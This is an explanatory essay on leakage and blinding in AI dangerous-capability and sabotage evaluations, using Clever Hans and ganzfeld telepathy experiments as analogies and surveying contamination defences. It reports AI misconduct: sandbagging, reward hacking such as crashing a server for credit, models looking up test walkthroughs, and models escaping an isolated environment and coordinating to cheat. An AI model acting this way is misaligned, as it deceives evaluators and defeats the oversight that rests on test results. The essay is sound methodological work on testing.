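# Leakage and Blinding Standards for Dangerous Capability Evaluations

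## What leaks in a test, and what blinding is for

Evaluators test advanced AI models to find out whether they could help someone cause serious harm and whether they would secretly work against their users. These tests fail when there is leakage, meaning that information reaches a participant who should not have it. The usual defence is blinding, which means preventing participants from knowing facts that would bias their behaviour. Psychologists worked with both ideas long before AI, and their standard example is a horse called Clever Hans.

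Hans, a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, answered questions by tapping a hoof. By 1904 newspapers were reporting on his feats, which seemed to include reading, arithmetic and recognising musical notes. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes a test that varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when Hans alone could see the card. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each sum knowing the total, he got 29 of 31 right.

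Hans was getting the answers from the questioner's posture. People who asked Hans a question bent forward a little to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. If he asked for 13 and stayed bent until 20, Hans tapped 20. Onlookers who did not know about the movements never noticed Pfungst making them, however closely they watched.

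Closing this channel (the path by which the information travelled) took several attempts. Hans still answered correctly when Pfungst held a slate in front of his own face, but got nothing right when somebody else held it. Von Osten then supplied blinders that were too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of these doubtful trials correctly. Von Osten counted them as blind trials, which made it appear that Hans could answer correctly about half the time without seeing the questioner. With larger blinders, Hans answered 6% correctly in the trials where he certainly saw nobody. Bystanders could also give Hans the answers. He once gave the right weekday for 4 dates out of 14, and his keeper, who had been standing there, turned out to know them.

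### The tests, and the decisions that rest on them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as aiding a biological or cyber attack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model enables a particular actor, or the model itself, to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also lists manipulation, deception and AI research as abilities worth testing.

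A sabotage evaluation tests a model's conduct, specifically whether it can or will covertly undermine the work or decisions of its users. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers cast four models as research assistants inside an AI company, gave them safety research to do, and left openings for doing it badly on purpose. They found no sabotage. The developer Anthropic treats sabotage as a separate category because it can be hard to respond to without long preparation, unlike a model's invention of false facts.

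Companies act on the results of dangerous capability tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the independent evaluator METR, finds that most developers' policies set capability thresholds and compare test results with them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches its "High" threshold before releasing it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also requires safeguards during development. Companies also consider evidence about how models tend to behave. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a model's propensities into account in decisions about some releases and high-risk internal uses. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) drew partly on alignment tests to rate the risk from its model Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

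Test scores can affect major decisions about a model, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after a few days of internal tests on an unreleased model called Astra, the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week halt to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release, with the largest planned run still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown both to Astra and to a security incident in July. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical. When the company released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety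 overview* (2026) described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Two days earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) had reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

### Four facts to hide

Evaluators need to keep test answers hidden from both the model and its developer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines contamination as the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data or in material the model can find during the test. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of a US government evaluation centre and found models looking up walkthroughs for hacking challenges online. A developer that knows the questions can train a model on them, or on very similar practice problems, even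 if no one intends to cheat.

For this purpose, the answers include any weakness in the scorer (the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded), since a model that finds one can get credit without solving the problem. One of the centre's tests required models to exploit a particular security flaw, but in at least 4.8% of the logs, a model got credit by crashing the server. Getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task is called reward hacking.

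The model should not be able to work out whether it is being tested. Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. A model that suspects this might sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. In a sabotage evaluation, the worry is that the model will behave well only because it suspects a test. Souly and colleagues concede that a model inclined to sabotage might act only when highly confident that it would not be caught, which weakens their clean result.

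A model that is aware of being tested does not always underperform. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, although its reasoning showed signs of awareness in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs. A model's stated suspicion can also be wrong. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while acting on the real internet.

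Graders should not know whose work they are grading. Pfungst took a similar precaution when he timed the horse against the questioner's head movements. The questioner kept the chosen number to himself so that the person holding the stopwatch could not anticipate when the horse ought to stop. Expectations can easily influence the grading of AI models too. The automatic grader that Souly and colleagues used flagged some runs as sabotage, but when people reviewed a sample, every flag in it was a false alarm. According to OpenAI, METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers disallowed successes that came from reward hacking. Because such judgements can halve a headline figure, reviewers should make them without knowing which company's model produced the runs.

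The last fact that can leak is which result somebody wants, and it should be kept from everyone who can affect the outcome. Von Osten believed that his horse Hans could hear questions people spoke only in their heads, and he ran trials to prove it. As he had predicted, 95% of the answers were wrong when he blocked the horse's hearing, and all 28 were right when he left it unblocked. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the hearing blocked. He attributed the difference to von Osten's autosuggestion.

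An AI model can cue the model under test, much as von Osten cued his horse. Souly and colleagues had one model simulate the user and environment for the model under test, and instructed it to look for misalignment. The simulating model sometimes made harmless tasks suspicious, and the tested models sometimes refused. In one case, it changed work on a model's mathematics into work on having the model solve pupils' homework instead of teaching them. The researchers removed the instruction in some versions of the test. A company cannot be blinded to its own hopes for a product, so in practice the safeguard is to have people who do not share those hopes run and score the test.

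### Errors in both directions

Suppose a model can solve 30% of a test's questions without having seen them, and the evaluators have set their danger threshold at 35%. A fifth of the questions have leaked. The model gets all of those right and 30% of the rest, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, or 44%, and the evaluators raise a false alarm.

Now suppose that nothing has leaked, but the model deliberately fails half the tasks it could do. Its true success rate is 30%, so it scores 0.5 × 30% = 15%. Both rates are under the threshold, so the verdict is still correct. But a model with a true rate of 60% would score 30% by doing the same thing, and the evaluators would clear it even though it is far over the threshold.

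In general, if *p* is the true rate and *c* the leaked share of the questions, the score rises to *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. If the model throws away a share *s* of its successes, the score falls to (1 − *s*)*p*. With a fifth of the questions leaked, any model with a true rate between about 19% and 35% sets off a false alarm. With half the successes thrown away, any model with a true rate between 35% and 70% scores below the threshold. The errors can also cancel. If the 30% model has seen a fifth of the questions and also throws away just under a third of its successes, it scores 30%. That score is correct, but an evaluator could not tell from it that both errors had occurred.

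*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls a missed danger a false negative and an overestimated one a false positive. A false positive can delay a developer by weeks and keep useful tools from people who defend computer systems. A false negative can put a dangerous model into general use. The *Singapore Consensus* judges that most risk evaluations already tend to underestimate the worst case. Weak elicitation (the effort made to draw out a model's best performance) can cause this even if the model does not deceive. OpenAI reports that when the UK institute raised the computing budget in a cyber test tenfold, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top of the range. So a low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, that the evaluators did not try hard enough, or that the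 model held back.

### Why telepathy experiments are a useful comparison

Psi is the supposed transfer of information by no known physical means, such as telepathy. In a common telepathy test, a sender looks at a target picture while a receiver in another room tries to identify it. The receiver then chooses among the target and several decoys. With three decoys, a receiver who has learned nothing has a one in four chance of being right.

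That known figure makes the design very sensitive to leaks. If a smudge on the picture gives the target away in one trial out of ten, the expected success rate becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, so 400 trials should produce about 130 hits instead of the 100 expected by chance. The standard deviation from luck alone is about 9 hits, so 130 is more than three standard deviations above chance. People who doubt telepathy will attribute such an excess to a leak or to a fault in the randomising or counting, while believers will attribute it to psi. The long dispute over the ganzfeld experiments, in which the receiver sits in mild sensory deprivation, was largely about which explanation was right.

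Both camps therefore had reason to look for leaks. Daryl Bem, a psychologist who argued in favour of psi, wrote that potentially the most fatal flaws were those that let a receiver learn the target "in normal sensory fashion" (quoted in The Skeptic's Dictionary, *sensory leakage*). The entry's examples include a reflection in the sender's glasses, creases on a picture that somebody had handled, and an experimenter who knew the target and unintentionally hinted at it. By 1895 psychologists had shown that senders could whisper without knowing it.

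A capability test has no such baseline. Multiple-choice questions do have a chance level, but everyone expects a good model to beat it, so a score above chance is not a sign of a leak. If a model solves 44% of a set of hacking problems, we can't tell from the score alone whether it had the skill to solve them or had seen leaked answers. Each new generation of models should score higher than the last, so a leak will look like progress. A telepathy experimenter can also choose a random target just minutes before the trial, whereas the answers to a capability test may have been on the internet for years before the model was trained.

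The subject may also actively look for ways to get the answers. Hans strained to see his questioner and tore at the lines when anyone tried to tie him, and The Skeptic's Dictionary advises psi experimenters to take precautions that would defeat a skilled magician. AI models have gone much further. CSIS recounts that OpenAI models in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, got into Hugging Face's systems, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. Weeks earlier, models in training had been using shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating, and they rebuilt the channel within days after OpenAI patched the flaws.

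Evaluators who have no chance level to compare against can still use Pfungst's method. He asked the same horse the same kind of question with the channel open and with it shut, and measured the leak by the drop in correct answers from 98% to 8%. He didn't need to know how often the horse would tap the right number by luck. An evaluator can give a model both published questions and new ones of equal difficulty, or the same task with and without signs of a test. This comparison captures the whole leak only if the channel is fully shut in the second condition, and the horse could often still see when it wore von Osten's small blinders.

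## How the telepathy experiments tried to close every channel

In the early 1970s, three parapsychologists, Charles Honorton, William Braud and Adrian Parker, separately borrowed a technique from perception research to test for telepathy. They thought a telepathic signal would be weak and that ordinary sights and sounds would drown it out. The technique, called the ganzfeld (German for "whole field"), replaces those sights and sounds with a uniform glow and a steady hiss. It also keeps the receiver alone, which should make ordinary communication harder.

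### One session, and the ways information could pass

*Does Psi Exist?* (Bem and Honorton, 1994) describes the usual procedure. An experimenter settles the receiver in a reclining chair in a soundproofed room, tapes halved ping-pong balls over the receiver's eyes, shines a red light on them and plays white noise through headphones. In another room, the sender concentrates on a randomly chosen picture or film clip. For about 30 minutes, the receiver says aloud whatever comes to mind. The experimenter then shows the receiver four items, the target and three decoys, and the receiver rates how well each one matches those impressions. The session is a hit if the target gets the highest rating, which should happen 25% of the time by guessing alone.

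The choice of target can bias the results before the session starts. For example, receivers often describe water. If water scenes are chosen as targets more often than the pictures shown alongside them, receivers will score extra hits even though no information has passed.

During the session, the sender may make a noise that reaches the receiver, or the experimenter, who is often listening to the receiver and taking notes. At judging, a print that the sender has handled may be marked or still warm, and an experimenter who has learned the target may hint at it. Even after the receiver has chosen, a sender who hears the choice before naming the target could claim to have been looking at that picture if nobody has recorded the target.

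### Forty-two studies and two verdicts

By 1981 researchers had reported 42 ganzfeld studies. Of these, 23 (55%) had statistically significant results, meaning that chance alone would produce a result that strong less than one time in twenty. Honorton and Ray Hyman, a cognitive psychologist and critic of parapsychology, each analysed the whole set, and the *Journal of Parapsychology* published their opposing conclusions in 1985.

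*Revisiting the Ganzfeld ESP Debate* (Williams, 2011), a review sympathetic to psi, sets out Hyman's objections. The first was to how studies were counted. Some had tried several versions of the procedure, and when Hyman counted each version separately, he got 80 studies and 25 successes, or 31%. He also found poor randomisation, weak security, statistical mistakes and opportunities for sensory cues, such as having the receiver judge the same picture the sender had handled. *Ganzfeld ESP*, an article in the Society for Psychical Research's Psi Encyclopedia, notes that using a duplicate picture for judging removes this problem, but some early experimenters had not used one.

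Hyman also worried that experimenters could choose among several measures of success. Harris and Rosenthal, in *Parapsychology*, count five in ganzfeld research. An experimenter might count only first choices, for instance, or add up the ranks that receivers gave the targets. With five independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, the chance that at least one comes out significant by luck is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true figure was lower because the measures overlapped, but it was still well above 5%.

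Hyman suspected that small exploratory runs were counted as studies only if they succeeded. Eight of the 42 studies had fewer than 20 sessions, and six of those eight were significant, although small studies should be less likely to reach significance.

Honorton accepted that using multiple measures was a problem, so he applied one measure, the share of hits, to every study that reported it. That left 28 studies, 12 of them significant, with a combined result 6.6 standard deviations above chance. He then removed the studies most open to suspicion. Without those that lacked duplicate pictures, the figure was still 4.35. Half of the studies came from two laboratories, Honorton's own and that of Carl Sargent at Cambridge, whose procedures a visiting psychologist later questioned. Without those two laboratories, the figure was 3.67. It would have taken 423 unpublished failures to cancel the result,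 a large number given that a single session lasts more than an hour.

This was a good answer to the suggestion that the hits were luck or selective reporting, but a weaker one on leaks, since removing the studies with handled pictures rules out only one channel. Parker himself and his colleague Nils Wiklund reviewed 49 reports and found only a handful without major potential flaws. Many of the better ones were Sargent's.

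### The rules of 1986

The journal had planned one more round of argument between Hyman and Honorton. One had submitted his reply and the other was working on an answer when they met at a conference in 1986. Over lunch they decided to write a paper together instead. The journal published *A Joint Communiqué* that year and reprinted it in 2018.

They agreed that the 42 studies showed a real excess of hits, that several different investigators had obtained it, and that neither selective reporting nor multiple analysis could reasonably explain it. They also agreed that the studies fell short of good standards on randomisation, sensory leakage, statistics and documentation. They disagreed about how serious those shortcomings were, whether the flawed studies had scored higher, and whether the excess was evidence for psi. They left the verdict to new experiments and wanted sceptics to run some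 of them. Most of the paper consists of rules for those experiments.

Investigators should eliminate every sensory path between sender and receiver, both during the session and at judging. To do this, they should use duplicate pictures and keep a proper record of the actual target.

The authors said the published report should state who chose the targets, what source of random numbers that person used and how they drew from it. In one of their worked examples, a staff member with no other role tosses a coin and shuffles numbered cards to find a starting point in a printed table of random digits. The first digits pick out a set of four pictures, and the staff member leaves the judging copy of that set for the experimenter. Further digits then pick the target, so the staff member handles the judging copy before there is a target to mark. The authors advised against the random functions built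 into microcomputers and asked for test results from any other generator. Hyman also wanted to compare each receiver's choice with the target from somebody else's session, where the two should match only as often as chance allows.

On judging, the report should explain how the people who knew the target stayed apart from the receiver and the receiver's experimenter until judging was over. It should give the instructions to the receiver, describe how the pictures were shown and the ratings recorded, and say how the receiver learned the answer.

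More than a fifth of the 28 studies that Honorton had pooled contained errors in their statistical tests, so the authors asked for an independent recheck before submission. They also asked investigators to choose their main tests before collecting data, declare in advance whether a study was exploratory or confirmatory, and demand stronger results if they used more than one measure. The last rule makes significance only slightly harder to reach. In a study of 20 sessions, nine hits are significant if hits are the only measure. With two measures, the simplest correction raises the requirement to ten.

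The broadest rule required published reports to include enough detail for readers to reconstruct the whole procedure. The authors knew that most sciences ask for less, but thought this necessary in a field where nobody could take replication for granted. They wanted reports to say how the experimenters were trained, where the participants came from, whether sender and receiver knew each other, and which picture was sent and which was chosen in every session. They thought a neutral body such as the US National Science Foundation should ideally sponsor a series of replications under rules from both camps, but did not expect this to happen.

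### The computer takes over

Honorton had already begun a series designed to meet such standards. At his Psychophysical Research Laboratories in Princeton, a computer ran most of each session, so the series became known as the autoganzfeld. From 1983 until funding ran out in 1989, eight experimenters conducted 354 sessions with 240 receivers.

A hardware random number generator chose the target from 80 still pictures and 80 short film clips, all on videotape. The computer played the target repeatedly to the sender, so nobody handled a picture and no second experimenter had to sit in the sender's room and know the target. At the end, the computer put the four candidates in random order and played them to the receiver, who rated them with a game paddle. The computer saved the ratings to disk before the sender came in and revealed the target. The experimenter did not know which set of four the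 computer was using until the candidates appeared on the screen.

Several dozen researchers, including well-known critics, examined the system, and Bem and Honorton report that all were satisfied with its security. Two mentalists, magicians who specialise in simulating telepathy, were also satisfied. One was Bem himself, and the other, Ford Kross, certified "excellent security against deception by subjects".

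Receivers scored 122 hits, or 34.5%, where chance predicted about 88. Bem and Honorton left one study of 25 sessions out of their main analysis because an uneven mix of targets had made correct guesses more likely. That study used a single set of four clips, including a tidal wave and a sex scene, and each clip was supposed to be the target 15 times. When the laboratory closed early, the tidal wave had been the target more often than the sex scene. Receivers readily mention water and rarely mention sex, so Bem and Honorton raised the hit rate expected from guessing from 25% to 34%. The actual rate was 64%, still far too high for luck. In the remaining 329 sessions there were 106 hits, or 32%, a result that luck would produce about once in 500 attempts.

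Hyman still had doubts about the randomisation, but he praised the design for removing most of the earlier experiments' flaws. A reader might then reasonably have concluded that ordinary channels could no longer explain the hits.

### Twelve feet from the sender

A few years after the laboratory closed, the University of Hertfordshire psychologists Wiseman, Smith and Kornbrot found a channel that the inspections had not dealt with. The experimenter might have heard the sender. They examined this possibility in *Assessing Possible Sender-to-Experimenter Acoustic Leakage in the PRL Autoganzfeld*, a draft of the paper they published in 1996 as *Exploring possible sender-to-experimenter acoustic leakage in the PRL autoganzfeld experiments*.

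The receiver sat in an industrial sound-isolation chamber, built as a room within a room. The experimenter sat in an open area about 12 feet from the sender's room, which was not built this way. During the session, both sender and experimenter listened to the receiver over headphones. If the receiver mentioned waves while the sender was watching a tidal wave, the sender might cheer or slap the chair. A faint noise after that remark would be enough to suggest to the experimenter that it was right, even if the experimenter made out no words and did not consciously notice the sound.

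The experimenter then had plenty of chances to pass this on to the receiver. After every session, the experimenter read the receiver's remarks back, pausing for comments. In 165 sessions, the experimenter also helped with the judging by pointing out similarities between the remarks and the clips. The sender therefore didn't need a direct channel to the receiver, because the experimenter could give the answer away without meaning to, as Clever Hans's questioners did.

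Wiseman and colleagues calculated that this need not have happened often. Guessing alone would have produced 266 misses and about 88 of the 122 hits. A cue that turned one in eight of those misses into a hit would have been enough to produce the other 34.

Rick Berger, one of the experimenters, recalled that during early testing the staff could sometimes hear the sender. They lined the sender's room with four inches of acoustic foam and had the word "silently" flash on the sender's screen. But the foam's British supplier and American manufacturer both told Wiseman and colleagues that it stops echoes within a room and does little to keep sound from getting out. The laboratory's 1983 annual report also suggested that senders could now become "more vocally involved", although the instruction to keep quiet remained. Nobody recorded the sender's voice, so we can't know which senders followed that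 instruction.

The researchers therefore tried to estimate how much sound could have got through. They measured someone saying "Yes" in a jubilant but controlled way and put the level at the sender's wall at 70 to 75 decibels. They subtracted 2 to 5 decibels for the foam and 3 to 9 for the distance to the experimenter. The wall would have blocked far more, but the published account described it only as "double", which could mean two sheets of wallboard with either an empty gap or some thickness of fibreglass between them. Such walls block 43 to 58 decibels in a laboratory. For the worst case, the researchers reduced the wall's figure by 7 decibels to allow for cracks, sockets and other weak points.

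Noise around the experimenter would have masked some of the sound. The receiver's voice in the headphones, the computer and its fan together produced perhaps 50 decibels in the worst case and 70 in the best. Psychologists disagree about how quiet a sound can be and still be heard unconsciously. The researchers set the threshold at 30 decibels below the masking noise, or a thousandth of its power, because some experiments had found effects at that level.

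| Gap in the wall | Worst case: sound reaching the experimenter | Worst case: relative to masking noise | Best case: sound reaching the experimenter | Best case: relative to masking noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 36 dB | −14 dB | 14 dB | −56 dB |
| 3.5 inches of fibreglass | 24 dB | −26 dB | 2 dB | −68 dB |
| 9.5 inches of fibreglass | 21 dB | −29 dB | −1 dB | −71 dB |

In the worst case, every figure is above the threshold of −30, so the experimenter might have picked up the sender unconsciously. In the best case, all are far below it. The worst-case figure for the thickest filling is close to the threshold. The separate allowances in the draft for that filling add up to 19 decibels instead of 21, which would put the sound at −31, just below the threshold.

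Between these extremes, whether the experimenter could detect the sender's cheer can depend solely on what fills the gap in the wall. At the worst-case sound levels, with an assumed 60 decibels of masking noise, the cheer arrives 24 decibels below the noise if the gap is empty, and the experimenter might detect it. If the gap contains 3.5 inches of fibreglass, the cheer arrives 36 decibels below the noise, which is too quiet to detect. These figures exclude sound travelling through the floor that the two areas shared, which the researchers could not estimate.

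So they tried to find out what was in the wall. Ephraim Schechter, another of the experimenters, remembered fibreglass, then thought it might have been foam, and suggested asking the others. Berger did not know but was sure that Honorton, who had died in 1992, had known. Nobody could produce blueprints. Former staff also disagreed about where a sound barrier had stood in the sender's room and which way the door had opened.

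Staff had apparently tested the laboratory's soundproofing. In the 1983 annual report they estimated that it cut sound by about 70 decibels, which would have made sound leakage very unlikely. Berger remembered people yelling behind the door while somebody held a Radio Shack sound meter outside and got no reading. But Wiseman and colleagues found no record of the test in the files they could trace, and some of Honorton's papers were lost or destroyed. A proper test would have used loudspeakers and microphones in both rooms, at several positions and frequencies, but by 1994 the rooms no longer existed.

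The results also could not show whether a leak had occurred. Receivers did better when the experimenter helped with the judging, as we would expect if there had been a leak. But the experimenters had started helping because receivers kept overlooking obvious matches, so believers in psi would expect the same improvement. Wiseman and colleagues suggested giving transcripts of the receivers' remarks to outside judges who did not know the targets. If those judges also beat chance, the experimenter's hints could not be the whole explanation. Wiseman and colleagues said they had shown only that a leak was possible, and they considered the autoganzfeld far better than most earlier work.

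Honorton's own team had reported a second leak. In about 80% of the sessions with film clips, the soundtrack was very faintly present in the receiver's headphones. The staff modified the equipment to remove it, but the experimenters began helping with the judging around the same time. Milton and Wiseman (1999), in *Does Psi Exist?*, point out that this overlap makes it impossible to measure the effect of the repair. They did not find any of the known leaks an immediately compelling explanation of the hits.

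### Replications that settled little

If a leak specific to the Princeton laboratory had produced the hits, other laboratories should not be able to reproduce them. Milton and Wiseman collected 30 studies from seven laboratories, all begun after the 1986 rules appeared. Over 1,198 sessions, the average effect was close to zero and the combined result was well within what chance would produce. They concluded that others had not replicated the autoganzfeld results, but left open whether those results were spurious or the later experimenters had failed to create the right conditions for psi.

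In response, Lance Storm and Suitbert Ertel added the older studies, for a total of 79, and got a strongly positive result. Milton and Wiseman replied that this brought back the flaws that the 1986 rules were supposed to remove. Bem, John Palmer and Richard Broughton added ten newer studies to the 30 and found a statistically significant hit rate of 30.1%. They also noticed that some experimenters had changed the procedure, for example by sending music instead of pictures. Studies close to the standard procedure averaged 31.2% hits, against 24% for the others. The distinction is sensible, but they drew it after Milton and Wiseman had published the null result, so it is better treated as a hypothesis for new experiments.

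Pooley (2024), in *Optimising methodological practices within psychology*, recounts that when Milton updated the analysis with nine more studies, the result was significant only if she included one very successful experiment with creative participants. Milton argued that one exceptional study could not show that a broad range of investigators were succeeding.

Later results have often been positive. One analysis of studies from 1997 to 2008 found 32% hits. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Delgado-Romero and Howard Telepathy Experiments*, two American psychologists who hoped to support the sceptical verdict ran eight studies and also got 32%. The most recent large analysis, *Stage 2 Registered Report* in the journal F1000Research, covers 78 studies from 1974 to 2020. In this format, reviewers approve the plan before the analysis begins, which limits the flexibility that Hyman complained about.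 The analysis found a small positive effect of 0.08 on a standardised scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.12, and the effect remained after tests for unpublished failures. Two reviewers approved the finished paper and one did not.

Registering an analysis cannot fix flaws in the sessions it includes, and this one again includes studies from before 1986. A hit rate of 30% is also very easy to produce by accident, since a leak in one session out of fifteen would be enough. Pooling more studies makes it clearer that the rate is above 25%, but it cannot show what caused the extra hits.

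That requires knowing what was in the wall. Bem and Honorton had described both the sender's and the receiver's rooms as sound-isolated, and they expected readers to find more detail in the laboratory's earlier report. They had no apparent reason to doubt either statement. The 1986 rules had called for an account of how the sender was kept apart from the receiver's experimenter, but the inspections concentrated on fraud and on the receiver, and Kross's certificate covered only cheating by subjects. One page recording the wall's construction and the meter readings would have answered most of the questions that Wiseman and colleagues asked the staff ten years later.

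The same applies to an AI evaluator who writes that a model "had no access" to the answers. The claim is only as reliable as the list of channels the evaluator checked, and a later reader can verify it only if the evaluator recorded who tested each channel, how, and with what result.

Some parapsychologists have since changed the design so that there is much less to check. Pooley notes that telepathy experiments are the hardest kind to protect, because somebody always knows the target. In a precognition experiment, the computer chooses the target only after the receiver has finished judging, so there is no sender to overhear and no handled picture whose smudges could reveal the target. Caroline Watt's team at the University of Edinburgh ran one with 240 receivers. They registered the plan in advance, kept the data in triplicate so that tampering would show, and had an outside programmer test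 the software. Receivers scored 72 hits, or 30%. Luck would produce at least that many about 4% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of anything unusual.

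## Keeping test questions out of training and out of the developer's hands

AI evaluations usually put the same questions to many models over months or years, whereas a telepathy target is used for a single session. Each time the questions are used or published, there is another chance that they will end up in training data.

### How questions reach training data

Developers train models on enormous collections of web text, which are likely to include a public benchmark (a standard set of test questions) unless somebody removes it. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, note that these collections have grown at least 10,000-fold since 2020. Filtering them for quality can make the problem worse. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that the more effective quality filters tend to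 rank test questions highly. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and a leaked question is among them, that question becomes about 20 times as common in what remains.

Test questions also spread outside the benchmark when people post solutions, quote sample questions in papers, or blog transcripts of models answering them. Copies can even get into data that developers prepare specially for training. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo3, a model whose developers publish everything they train it on. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark that the developers had used to evaluate Olmo3. The copies were in the data for the last training stage, during which Olmo3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9%. The researchers think the copies probably caused that rise.

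Evaluators can leak questions themselves by typing them into a chatbot. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed 212 papers that tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, whose terms allowed OpenAI to train on what users typed. They exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks, a rough total because the reviewers sometimes had to assume that a paper had used a whole dataset. OpenAI could have trained on all of these samples but may have used fewer. It promised not to train on prompts sent through its API, the interface for programmers, but the API opened only in March 2023, and some researchers kept using the free website after that. These prompts may be better training material than questions from the web because they include instructions for the task and sometimes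 the answer.

A developer can also exploit a test without seeing the questions, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the best. Suppose a company builds 27 versions that would all average 50%, and chance shifts each score independently with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 27 will score about 60%. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Meta tested 27 private versions on a public leaderboard before it released Llama 4.

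### Hiding, marking and replacing questions

The most direct defence is a held-out set of questions that the evaluator keeps private. The nonprofit MLCommons uses one in its AILuminate benchmark. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark as a test of whether chatbots resist prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. The test covers 12 categories of hazard and has separate hidden and practice prompts. MLCommons (2026) also keeps prompts in reserve to replace those that no longer distinguish between models. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on the BenchRisk rating scheme, while the median for 26 benchmarks was 5.

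A held-out test set can become less useful with repeated use, even if it stays off the web. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, a developer preparing for the official AILuminate test can first take an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private grader. This helps developers find and fix problems, but a good official score afterwards partly reflects the practice. MLCommons expects the benchmark to degrade over time.

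Authors who want to publish their questions can encrypt the files to keep web scrapers from collecting the text, but this does not stop a reader from decrypting a question and posting it. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) also relays the advice to refuse to test any closed model whose developer will not exclude the prompts from training.

Another option is a marker string, or canary string, a unique sequence of characters placed in a benchmark's files so that developers can find and discard those files. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, introduced the idea in 2022. Many later benchmarks use an extended version of the BIG-bench marker so that a filter searching for the original will catch them too. If a model can recite the marker, at least some marked documents got into its training data.

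Several leading models can reproduce a canary string, a marker placed in test files so that developers can filter them out of training data. The post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. This does not prove that they trained on the test questions, since the marker also appears in blog posts about evaluation. The evidence is stronger for GPT-4. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays a test in which the base version of the model perfectly recalled large portions of the code for four of 19 tasks.

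*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers work only if developers know about them and choose to act on them. According to a commenter on the canary post with direct knowledge of Gemini, Google chooses not to filter by marker and instead removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the marker is there. This catches unmarked copies, which a marker filter would miss. But it depends on Google knowing about the benchmark, and it may miss a discussion that gives away an answer without quoting the question. A marker filter would catch that discussion if its author had included the marker. The commenter would have used both methods, which seems right because searching for a fixed string takes little compute.

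Markers can also reveal a leak from a private question set, as long as the markers themselves are secret. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate, attaches a marker to every private question and searches models' output for exact and near matches. However, it also publishes this marker in its public repository. If a model outputs the marker, it may have come from the repository rather than the private questions, and this would be hard to rule out. Evaluators could avoid the problem by putting a different secret marker in each recipient's copy of the private questions, which would also show whose copy had leaked.

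Evaluators can also write new questions after the developer has finished collecting training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) recounts that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Such a large difference is hard to explain without a leak, but smaller differences are ambiguous because newer questions may be harder or cover different subjects.

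*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) proposes a standard for a fair comparison. If there were no leak, someone who saw only the text of a question should be unable to tell which set it came from. GSM1k, a set of maths problems, comes close to this standard. It was matched to the older benchmark GSM8K on how many people could solve the problems, how many steps they took and how large the answers were. Braun advises benchmark authors to reserve a matched second set before they publish. The simplest way is to write all the questions first and divide them at random.

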